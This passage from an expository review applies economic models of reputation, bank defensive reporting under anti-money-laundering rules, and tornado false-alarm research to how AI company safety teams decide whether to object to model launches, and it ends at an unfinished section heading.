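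The reasoning starts from the last round, when advisers no longer need to protect their reputations. Honest advisers report what they see, and alarmists object regardless. If the decision-maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest, an objection raises the estimate of danger from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if they are certain the adviser is honest. An honest adviser therefore wants to enter the last round with a reputation for honesty, because only then will the decision-maker act on a true warning.

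In the first round, alarmists object more often than honest advisers do, so any objection makes the adviser look more like an alarmist. Suppose the alarmist always objects and the decision-maker again starts at even odds that the adviser is honest. An objection lowers that probability to 20% if the launch proves safe, and still lowers it to 43% if the launch proves dangerous. An approval raises it to 100%, even if the launch proves dangerous, because only an honest adviser would have approved.

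An honest adviser who sees danger must now choose between objecting, which improves the current decision, and approving, which protects their influence over the next one. With these figures, honesty remains worthwhile until the second round matters about 12 times as much as the first. Beyond that point, honest advisers start to approve some launches they believe are dangerous. A larger share of objections then comes from alarmists, so each objection does more damage to the reputation of whoever raises it. Alarmists also begin to object less often. If the second round matters enough, both kinds of adviser end up giving the same advice whatever they see, and the decision-maker learns nothing from it.

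A safety team afraid of seeming alarmist is in a similar position. It expects to review many more models, some more dangerous than the current one, and may save its credibility for those. Morris found that complete silence is certain only when the current decision is unimportant compared with later ones, so the most information should be lost on the decisions that matter least. That is somewhat reassuring for a company whose launches vary in importance at random, but less so if each model is more capable than the last, because the current launch will then always seem less worth objecting to than later ones.

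This kind of silence does harm mainly by making approvals less reliable. If the selective team from the earlier example withheld half of its objections at random, the chance of danger after an objection would still be 29.6%, but the chance after an approval would rise from 1.2% to 3.2%. An executive who looked only at the objections would see a restrained team whose warnings were worth heeding, and would have no sign of the increased risk after an approval.

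Concern for reputation also does some good by making alarmists moderate their advice and helping the decision-maker identify them. Morris shows that whether these gains exceed the loss from honest advisers staying silent depends on the stakes. The model also offers a way to think about warnings from people who are leaving a company. They no longer have influence there to protect, so honest people and alarmists can both speak freely, and the listener still cannot tell them apart.

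### The mechanic nobody hires

Ely and Välimäki (2003) reached a harsher result in *Bad Reputation*, using an example about car repairs. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) set out the example in *When is Reputation Bad?* and asked how far it generalises.

A car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth, say, 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth -2, and staying away is worth 0. An honest mechanic has the same interests as the motorist, while a bad one replaces every engine. Each motorist comes once and can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

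Suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that a mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After eight in a row, those odds are more than 2 to 1, and nobody will hire the mechanic again.

Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and finds that the eighth car also needs a new engine. Replacing this one too would put the mechanic out of business. A tune-up would be wrong for this car, but it would prove that the mechanic is not the bad type. A mechanic who cares enough about future business will do the tune-up.

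The eighth motorist can work this out and stays away, because getting a tune-up whatever is wrong with the car is worth less to them than not coming. Seven replacements are therefore enough to end the business, so the mechanic has the same reason to avoid the seventh. The argument repeats at six, at five and so on back to the first customer, who does not come either. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets* (2024) gives the exact condition. If customers always return to a mechanic they know to be honest, then nobody ever hires a mechanic of unknown type who is patient enough. With the payoffs used here, that means a mechanic who puts at least three-quarters of the total weight on the future. If customers are less suspicious at the start, the argument takes more steps but reaches the same result.

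For a safety team, recommending a delay corresponds to replacing the engine, and approving the launch corresponds to the tune-up. Suppose product managers can choose whether to consult the team, each cares only about their own product, and they hear that the team delayed the last several launches. An honest reviewer who fears that another delay will deter the next manager from asking approves a launch that ought to wait. Managers expect this, so they regard the review as a formality and stop consulting the team. In Morris's model, by contrast, the team is still consulted but says nothing useful.

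Ely and colleagues found that the result holds only if clients are free to stay away and every kind of conduct that would attract them carries some risk of looking like the work of a bad adviser. They argue that the same problem can affect doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund. Letting clients learn how earlier advice turned out does not solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate.

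Clients still come if they think it likely enough that the adviser gives honest advice whatever the consequences. In the car example, a one-in-three chance suffices. The adviser can also keep clients through a visible act that the bad type would never perform. Ely and colleagues let the mechanic give customers money, and a large enough gift brings the customers back. A safety team might get a similar effect by lending its own engineers to fix the launches it delays, which an obstructive team would be unlikely to do.

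### Where a company differs

Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss when all of them have long-run objectives. This condition fits a chief executive and a head of safety who expect to work together for years better than it fits product managers who each have one launch to defend. When a safety team can withhold approval, consulting it is no longer optional. The team does not need to attract clients, so the mechanic's problem cannot arise in the same form, and its objections are no longer cheap talk because they bind.

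Morris's results hold only when the evidence is soft, meaning expert judgement that the adviser cannot prove afterwards. If advisers can show what they saw, concern for their reputation pushes them towards honesty. A safety team has much hard evidence, such as test scores and logs of a model's behaviour, but it must rely mostly on judgement to decide what that evidence implies about harm outside the laboratory. The pressure to keep quiet should therefore be weakest when a model fails a test with a preset limit, and strongest when a reviewer has a bad feeling about a model that passed.

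Morris also assumes that the decision-maker cannot reward accurate advice or commit in advance to a rule for responding to it. A company can do both, but it has trouble knowing which advice was accurate. In the model, the truth is revealed after every round, whereas neither a delayed launch nor a harmless one settles whether the team was right. Sobel's route to credibility, a record of being right about things that matter, is therefore slow.

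In Morris's model, the decision-maker suspects the adviser only of being alarmist. Inside an AI company, some people may suspect the safety team of exaggerating while others suspect it of telling management what it wants to hear. Morris notes that if an adviser might be biased in either direction with equal probability, honest advice is still possible when there are only two messages to choose from. With more messages, advisers tend to choose ones near the middle, and a safety team in that position might describe most launches as moderately risky.

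Safety reviewers are more likely to stay silent when company leadership appoints them. The adviser in Morris's model wants a good reputation only so that later advice will be heeded, but Morris points out that his first-round results do not depend on why the adviser cares about reputation. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group. A member's wish for another term could therefore have the same effect as a wish for influence, even if the member expected no future decision to matter much.

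All of this is theory, so it shows that silence can be a sensible choice for an honest team, but not how often safety teams choose it.

### Seniority, competition and empty threats

Some recent models change who bears the risk of being wrong. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The organisation always follows safe advice, and nobody then learns whether the risky option would have worked. If it follows risky advice, everyone sees the result. The expert therefore recommends the risky option only when its chance of success exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is the standing the expert would lose through a failure, divided by the sum of that loss and the standing they would gain through a success. If the loss is four times the gain, the cut-off is 80%. If it is nine times the gain, the cut-off is 90%.

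Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the cut-off rises with an expert's reputation, provided that failures become more damaging relative to successes as that reputation grows. For a safety team, approving a launch is the risky advice and objecting is the safe advice, so its most respected members would object most often. This is the opposite of what Morris's model predicts for an honest adviser. Any penalty for missing a danger would strengthen the tendency. But the result depends on objections going untested. Where executives often override the team, people see what happens after the launch, so objecting also puts the reviewer's reputation at risk.

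*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge choosing between two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Both want only to be chosen. In many earlier models, speakers who want to seem competent shift their claims towards what the listener already believes. In this model, the judge has some rough knowledge and can rule out any claim that conflicts with it. If she can rule out neither claim, she favours the more extreme one. This removes the quack's advantage in making moderate, plausible claims, so the expert can tell the truth without being at a disadvantage.

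A chief executive with an internal safety team and an outside assessor is in a somewhat similar position, although both of them probably know something. In this model, an "extreme" assessment can be that a system is unusually safe or unusually dangerous, so the rule doesn't mean the executive should always side with the gloomier report. It suggests that an executive who habitually accepts the more moderate of two assessments encourages both parties to write moderate ones. The model leaves out any interest the speakers have in the decision itself, which is what a safety team mainly cares about.

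Managers may not be able to keep a safety team honest by threatening to stop listening for good if they catch it exaggerating. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, examine this threat for a decision-maker who has only one source of expertise. The threat works in theory, but once the expert has lied, carrying it out leaves both sides worse off, so they have every reason to talk it over and start again. An expert who foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

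Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the decision-maker cannot get close to their ideal outcome if the two sides can always renegotiate. The best they can do is compromise. In one such compromise, the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker concedes part of what the expert wants. In the uniform example with a bias of 0.2, a danger of 0.3 would make the decision-maker want precaution of 0.3 and the team want 0.5, and they would settle on a level above 0.3 but below 0.4. An executive who wants candid reports from a cautious safety team may therefore have to accept more caution than they would choose if they knew the facts themselves. The compromise holds only if both sides can observe the truth afterwards, which is again hard to arrange for rare harms.

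### Better tests or fewer objections

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) analyses the case closest to constant objection. An authority receives an imperfect signal of whether a building is under threat and decides whether to order people out. The occupants see only the order and decide whether to obey. An evacuation burdens both the authority and the occupants, but it burdens the occupants more.

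The cry-wolf outcome occurs when the authority wants the occupants to leave even after a reassuring signal, but they would leave only if they knew the signal was alarming. The authority then orders an evacuation after every alarming signal and some reassuring ones. The occupants, who cannot tell which kind of signal prompted an order, obey only some of the time.

The same structure fits a safety team that wants a delay whenever the risk exceeds 1% and an executive who wants one only above 10%. If the base rate is still 5% and the team's tests correctly classify 80% of dangerous launches and 80% of safe ones, a launch that fails the tests has a 17% chance of being dangerous and one that passes has a 1.3% chance. Both risks exceed the team's 1% threshold, and in equilibrium it objects to every launch that fails and about a quarter of those that pass. It therefore objects to 43% of launches,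 and the executive acts on only some of the objections.

If the tests improve to 90% accuracy, the risk after a pass falls to 0.6%. The team no longer wants to delay launches that pass, so it objects only after a failed test, which happens in 14% of cases. The risk after a failed test is 32%, so the executive delays the launch whenever the team objects. The team objects less often although nobody asked it to, and neither side has changed its view of how much risk is acceptable.

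Rigos and colleagues conclude that better detection is the best remedy. Raising the cost of issuing orders can also restore obedience, as a quota on objections might, but they consider it wasteful because the authority bears the extra cost even when the threat is real. They recommend announcing drills rather than ending them, since occupants who know they are in a drill have no reason to take the next real order less seriously. The equivalent for a safety team would be to label precautionary or practice objections as such.

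The paper does not test the model against evacuation data, and its remedy works only if the people receiving the orders know that detection has improved. An executive who still thinks the tests are right only 80% of the time would treat the team's new, better-founded objections much like the old ones.

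## Why blame for missed dangers produces too many warnings

In most cheap-talk models, an adviser objects too often because they want more caution than the decision-maker does. A safety team that agrees with its managers about risk may still object too often if people blame it for missing a danger but not for causing a needless delay. The best evidence on this asymmetry comes from banks, which must tell the government about customers who may be laundering money.

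### What banks have to report

Money laundering usually means moving criminal money so that it looks legitimate, though the law also covers moving lawful money to finance terrorism. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals know the limit and split their deposits to stay below it, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files whenever it judges activity to be suspicious. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't tell what will trigger a report. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which forwards them to investigators.

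A bank can pay heavily for failing to report suspected money laundering. In the mid-2000s, Riggs Bank paid $25 million, Arab Bank $24 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million. Regulators do not fine a bank for reporting an innocent customer. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) notes that federal law also tries to protect the bank if that customer sues, although the bank may still lose the customer's business. Filing a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, so a bank in doubt has good reason to file. When a bank files to avoid punishment, whether or not it suspects anything, regulators call it defensive filing.

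### A model of the bank and the investigator

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, gave the first formal analysis of how this enforcement works, and a journal published the paper in 2011. The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single transfer that is either legal or laundering. Suppose that 5% of transfers are laundering. Events then run in this order:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that is correct 80% of the time.
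2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which has its own cost. A bank that has not monitored knows too little to complete the form.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and chooses how hard to investigate. Its effort is the probability that it discovers the truth, and the cost rises with the square of the effort.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

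In an example with 10,000 transfers, 500 are laundering. If a bank reports only the transfers with high signals, it files 400 reports on launderers and 1,900 on innocent customers, so a reported transfer has a 17.4% chance of being laundering. If the bank reports every transfer, the government's estimate stays at 5%, because the reports no longer separate suspicious transfers from the rest.

The bank reports transfers with a low signal to keep its own costs down, not to mislead anyone. Such a transfer still has a 1.3% chance of being laundering. If the bank doesn't report it, the expected fine is 1.3% of the full fine, multiplied by the chance that the government finds out. Once the full fine multiplied by that chance exceeds 77 times the cost of a report, reporting is cheaper even when the signal is low, so the bank reports everything.

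### Three outcomes as the fine rises

Suppose monitoring a transfer costs as much as filing a report, and a government with no information would discover the truth about 20% of transfers. Takáts's formulas then give three outcomes, with fines measured in multiples of the cost of one report.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 10,000 transfers | Probability of crime, given a report | Launderers prosecuted, out of 500 |
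|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 150 | Does not monitor | 0 | no reports | 100 |
| About 590 to 1,480 | Reports high signals only | 2,300 | 17.4% | 283 |
| Above about 1,480 | Reports everything | 10,000 | 5% | 100 |

Reporting everything produces no more prosecutions than reporting nothing, because neither shows the government which transfers are more suspicious. The government's best effort on any transfer is proportional to the probability of crime. When the bank is selective, the government discovers the truth about 70% of the transfers with a report and 5% of those without one. These add up to 2,000 transfers, of which 283 are laundering. When the bank reports everything or nothing, the government still discovers the truth about 2,000 transfers, but only 100 are laundering. Universal reporting is the worst of the three outcomes, because it catches no more criminals than silence and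 the bank has paid to monitor and report.

Takáts calls this pattern an information Laffer curve, after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. No stable outcome exists for fines between about 150 and 590 unless the players randomise. If the bank does not monitor, the government investigates every transfer fairly hard, so a fine in this range makes monitoring worthwhile. But once the bank reports selectively, the government mostly leaves unreported transfers alone, so the same fine is too weak to keep the bank monitoring.

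The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that fears greater harm investigates harder, so an unreported crime is more likely to be discovered and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. If the harm rises by a quarter in this example, the highest fine that still allows selective reporting drops from about 1,480 to 1,190. Takáts therefore regards the higher fines that followed the USA Patriot Act of 2001 as a mistake, though an intuitive one.

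### When fines alone can work

A fine has to be high enough to make the bank monitor and low enough that it doesn't report everything. Takáts shows that a fine can do both only if

*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − *α*) × (2*δ* − 1) ÷ (1 − *δ*)

where *m* is the cost of monitoring a transfer, *c* the cost of filing a report, *α* the base rate and *δ* the accuracy of the signal. With a base rate of 5% and an accuracy of 80%, the multiplier is 0.95 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2, so monitoring can cost at most 2.85 times as much as reporting. Better signals relax the limit. At 90% accuracy it rises to 7.6.

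Suppose that monitoring costs five times as much as reporting. The government would then need a fine of about 2,520 to make the bank monitor, but the bank starts to report everything once the fine reaches 1,480. The government can solve this problem by charging a reporting fee equal to the bank's own cost of filing. The fee doubles the cost of a report and raises the limit to 5.7, so any fine between about 2,630 and 2,960 leads to selective reporting.

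The fee works by making false alarms expensive for the bank. Takáts also justifies it as a charge for making all other reports less valuable, an effect that a bank otherwise has no reason to consider. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole without weakening the incentive. In an extension of the model where signals and monitoring effort vary continuously, fines alone generally do not achieve the best result, and a fee is needed.

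### The American record

Takáts compared the model with American data on fines, reports and prosecutions. Fines and restitution payments for laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failure to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed by banks and other deposit-takers rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Estimates of money laundered stayed near 8% of GDP, yet federal laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

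Filing kept growing after the period Takáts studied. Unger and van Waarden report that deposit-takers filed 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007, and that financial institutions filed 733,000 in 2008.

These trends fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Prosecutions began to fall two years before the Patriot Act and three years before FinCEN's fines began, so the steepest increases in punishment cannot have started the decline. Suspicious activity reports also cover other federal crimes, such as computer offences and fraud by a bank's own staff, so investigators may have used them in cases that laundering statistics leave out. Better evidence of defensive filing comes from FinCEN, which handled the reports and complained in 2005 that banks increasingly believed they could avoid scrutiny by filing more, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified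 is suspicious".

### What inspections did to Italian banks

The most careful test comes from Italy, and its results are more favourable to enforcement. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. It used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change over the same period at uninspected banks. The preferred version also matched the two groups on features such as size, region and earlier reporting.

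Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%, or 3.6 a quarter. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports and rates their risk, rated slightly more than half of the extra reports high-risk. If banks had merely been protecting themselves, most of the extra reports should have been poor ones. The share of high-risk reports did not change significantly, so an investigator could learn about as much from each report as before, and had more of them.

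After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they considered high-risk and only 7% more that they considered low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at spotting suspicious transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they had. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the unit's ratings of the reports did not change.

Nearly all the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Inspections without disciplinary action had no clear effect on the number of reports. Banks were therefore responding to blame, as Takáts assumed, but they did not overwhelm the authorities with useless reports.

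This result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit, but it contradicts the idea that pressure always dilutes information. Many Italian banks were probably well below that limit. The median bank filed two reports a quarter, and banks as a whole filed about one for every 5,000 transactions of €15,000 or more. A reprimand is also a much milder punishment than a $50 million fine. The study has some limits, since the authorities did not choose banks for inspection at random, quality was measured by a risk rating rather than by convictions, and the authors worked for the institutions whose inspections they were assessing.

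*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy in slightly earlier years. In 2009 Italy stopped relying on fixed criteria and asked banks to use their own judgement about risk. Reports then grew faster than banking activity. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009, which suggests banks had started to report on weaker evidence.

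But the share fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011, then rose to 5.4% in 2012. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new computer system at the unit. A backlog makes the figures even harder to interpret, because in 2011 the unit analysed 37% fewer reports than it received from financial firms. The evidence therefore supports a burst of poor reports just after the reform better than it supports a lasting problem.

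The paper's statistical analysis adds little to this. Its measure of how much evidence banks required is based on the number of reports per recorded crime, with the sign reversed, so it falls almost automatically when reports rise. The text describes a negative relation between this measure and the rate of laundering, but the coefficients in the table are positive. By the paper's own rules, a positive relation would mean that banks required more evidence than was best for deterring crime, which is the opposite of crying wolf. The paper also infers from its theory that banks missed fewer crimes, but does not measure this.

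### The Dutch exception

In 2005 the Netherlands also gave its banks more discretion, but there the number of reports fell. Businesses other than money-transfer firms filed 50,631 reports in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' 2007 reports suspicious enough to pass on to prosecutors. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference from the United States largely to punishment. The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and in three-quarters of cases the prosecutor settled on a sum between €175 and €11,250. They see these low fines as part of a legal culture that prefers advice and negotiation to heavy penalties, and doubt that the United States could simply copy them.

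Low fines, fewer reports and more convictions fit Takáts's prediction, but other changes could explain much of the pattern. In 2005 the Dutch government also raised the threshold for automatic reports by banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut the number of reports even if the banks' attitude had stayed the same. The intelligence unit could check reports against police, tax and social security records, so it deserves some of the credit for good information. The figures on how many reports were suspicious cover only 2007, so they cannot show that quality improved.

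Since that fall in reporting, the number of unusual transactions that banks report has "risen sharply", according to DNB, the Dutch central bank. The increase came as banks worked harder to comply with the law and supervisors gained more powers, which fits the view that mild enforcement had kept the numbers down. By September 2022 DNB was calling for a sharper focus on risk, according to Vixio's *The Fight Against Money Laundering Needs More Focus, Acknowledges DNB* (2022).

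### American regulators change the penalties

The United States is now trying to reduce the pressure on banks. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule intended to move banks away from "check-the-box" compliance and towards giving investigators "highly useful information" about the most serious threats. Under the rule, once a bank had properly set up its anti-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The proposal also accepts that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

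The Federal Reserve followed in July with a proposal to focus on "significant or systemic" failures, as described in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN had already moved in September 2025 to reconsider a rule that would have made investment advisers file suspicious activity reports for the first time, according to Compliance Chief 360's *FinCEN Proposes Broad Reforms in AML Enforcement and Rulemaking*. It later delayed that rule until January 2028.

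The April proposal resembles one of Takáts's suggestions, a safe harbour in which supervisors would promise not to fine a bank for some period if it had a good reporting record. The model predicts that banks will file fewer defensive reports if the rule makes them less likely to be punished for a single missed crime. FinCEN's summary of the proposal does not mention a reporting fee, so a needless report would still cost a bank little.

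Judging banks by results could also create new uncertainty. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* objects that a bank controls the quality of its monitoring and reporting, but not whether the police make good use of a report or prosecutors pursue a case. A bank that fears being judged on what it can't control may keep filing reports defensively.

### From banks to safety teams

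A safety reviewer faces a similar asymmetry. If an approved launch causes a disaster, investigators will find the reviewer's approval on file, but an unnecessary delay leaves no such evidence. As in the evacuation example, a launch that passes tests that are 80% accurate has only a 1.3% chance of being dangerous, so a reviewer who shares the executive's 10% threshold should approve it. But if being blamed for a disaster would be more than 77 times as bad for the reviewer as making an objection, they will still object.

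An objection made for this reason protects the reviewer whether or not anyone acts on it. Once a bank has filed a report, the government cannot fine it for that transfer, even if no investigator reads the report. Similarly, a reviewer whose objection is on file has a defence if leadership overrides it and harm follows. Someone who objects mainly for protection therefore has little reason to press the point or make the objection easy to act on. A company might be able to recognise defensive objections by the reviewer's lack of interest in what happens next.

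Takáts's condition on costs looks harder to meet for a safety team than for a bank. Testing a new model thoroughly may take weeks, while writing that it needs more study takes minutes, so the ratio between the two could be far above 2.85. Blame severe enough to make staff test carefully would then also make them object regardless of what the tests showed. But colleagues may resent the delay an objection causes, and a reviewer appointed by leadership may fear losing the post. These risks discourage needless objections, much as a reporting fee does, but they also discourage justified ones.

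Constant objection may also weaken the incentive to build safer products. In the model of dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, a person tempted to launder money compares the chance of being reported if guilty with the chance of being reported if innocent. When banks report nearly everyone, staying honest offers little protection from a report, so reporting deters less crime. Similarly, if a product team expects an objection to every launch, it has less reason to do extra safety work, because that work will not prevent the delay.

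The biggest difference from banking is that a safety team can explain its reasons at length. In Takáts's model, the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. The real form ran to three pages, but the agencies received hundreds of thousands a year. An AI company makes far fewer launch decisions, and an executive can read the test results, ask questions and find out which of two objections worries the team more. Like severity grades, reasons that differ from case to case can make objections informative even when the team always objects.

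Fear of blame can also make the explanations longer. Takáts cites a finding that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, and suspects such growth may be another form of crying wolf. A safety team that expects to be blamed for any risk it left out has a reason to list every risk, and an executive could then read the whole document without learning which risk mattered.

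A company can also judge its safety team more fairly than a government can judge a bank. Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided not to report. A safety team's test results remain on file, so after an accident the company can ask whether approval was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A reviewer who trusted the company to do this would have less need to object defensively. But some of the blame reviewers fear is self-blame, and management's promise to be understanding won't do much to reassure someone who believes a wrong approval could kill many people.

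## How people respond to repeated false alarms

A listener should believe a warning less if the same source has often been wrong, but may still have good reason to act on it. Someone who can reach a basement in two minutes might sensibly go there even if nine in ten tornado warnings are false alarms. Much of the evidence on whether people behave this way concerns weather warnings.

About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms. Researchers have measured false alarms in two ways. The actual false-alarm ratio is the share of an area's warnings that no tornado followed, and the perceived ratio is what residents believe that share to be. The two are often only weakly related, which explains some of the disagreement between studies.

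### Places with more false alarms

The strongest sign that false alarms lead to deaths comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of tornado warnings were false alarms, after allowing for differences such as a tornado's intensity and the length of advance warning. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

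These effects are large, but the study has no data on how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 counties within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. For each extra percentage point in a county's actual false alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action fell by about 2%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 5%.

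That result is weaker than a sample of 804 suggests. The actual ratio varied only between the 17 counties, and only 11% of the sampled households responded. The ratio also covered the year of the storm, so it would tend to be lower in a county that a tornado had just hit. Residents there may have sheltered more simply because a tornado was coming.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such link. It used four online surveys of 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states. On average, about 88% of the tornado warnings in the respondents' counties over the previous five years had been false, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action. Respondents were recalling their own behaviour, in some cases perhaps long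 afterwards, so this was a less sensitive test than interviews held within weeks.

### What residents believe about false alarms

People tend to think that warnings are more accurate than they are. Lim and colleagues found that people perceived an average false alarm ratio of 39%, less than half the actual figure, and that the correlation between perceived and actual ratios was about 0.01. In the telephone interviews, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual ratio in most areas was above 50%.

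Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, matched a large regional survey to the Weather Service's archives and concluded that people's views of how accurate tornado warnings were partly reflected local experience. Respondents who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged trust, so forecasters cannot protect their credibility just by issuing fewer warnings.

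Survey results differ even on the direction of false alarms' effect on behaviour. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates in Nebraska and found that the odds of a student initially sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each extra point in the perceived false-alarm ratio, according to Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021) in *Socio-meteorology*. Trainor and colleagues found no significant relationship, while Lim and colleagues found that the odds of protective action rose by about 0.8% per point.

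The question about false alarms may have measured how closely people follow warnings, since respondents who reported more false alarms did not rate the warnings as less accurate. Someone who shelters every time will notice more of the times when nothing happened. The rise therefore probably doesn't mean that false alarms encourage people to shelter. A thesis, *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, reports the similarly odd result that people with more warning fatigue trusted forecasters more.

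In the same surveys, about 58% of people said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. The most common change in feeling when a warning proved false was relief. A product manager would probably not feel relieved to learn that an objection that delayed a launch by a month was unfounded.

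Officials have been more willing to blame false alarms after particular disasters. After a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters then reduced the national false-alarm ratio from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, but they also detected fewer storms. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties by about the same amount, so reducing false alarms at the expense of warning time would achieve little.

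People may start calling warnings routine after only a few. In October 2018, floods killed 15 people in the Aude region of France after residents had dismissed an orange alert, the second-highest level. An interior ministry representative said that forecasters used orange so often that people no longer took it into account. But Adam (2020) points out in *VigiFlood* that there had been only three earlier orange alerts for rain and flooding that year. The latest had come days before, and the rain it warned of had soaked the ground, which probably made the next flood worse. That earlier alert therefore gave residents more reason to take the next one seriously.

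### An experiment with icy roads

Surveys cannot separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that differs between places. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, isolated that effect in a laboratory experiment in which 354 students managed a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze exceeded 20%.

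Most students received advice from a computer aid. The aid recommended salt once the chance of freezing reached 10% for some students, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Half of the students with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only a temperature forecast.

| Aid recommends salt at | Nights it recommended salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
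|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |
| No aid | none | none | none | $1,084 | not tested |

The 10% aid closely resembles the routine objector. It recommended salt on 56 of 60 nights, including every night it froze, and students who relied on it did no better than students with no advice. They made the decision it recommended only 5% more often than people without advice would have, compared with 11% for the 20% aid. Across both forms of the advice, the difference in compliance between the two aids was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

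The students still discounted the 10% aid too much. It was right 32% of the time, well above the 20% at which salting was worth the money, and always following it would have cut their nightly cost from $1,084 to about $963. False alarms explain only part of this gap, since the control group also salted less than it should have. People may dislike paying a sure cost to avoid an uncertain loss.

The aid also lost influence when it warned too rarely. Students with the 40% aid acted in line with its advice no more often than people without advice would have, probably because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

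Later writers have cited this experiment as evidence both for and against a cry-wolf effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn report that very high false-alarm rates made decisions worse, but that lowering the rate slightly from the economically best level did not significantly help. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), they call the first result evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues list the paper among those that found no such effect, apparently because of the second result.

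Adding the probability to the advice improved decisions more than changing the number of warnings did. With the probability, even the 10% aid led to slightly better decisions than the best advice-only aid. Students' overall compliance with the 10% aid hardly changed, so they were presumably getting better at telling which recommendations to ignore. Severity grades would help an executive faced with a routine objector in the same way.

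### Hospitals and air traffic control

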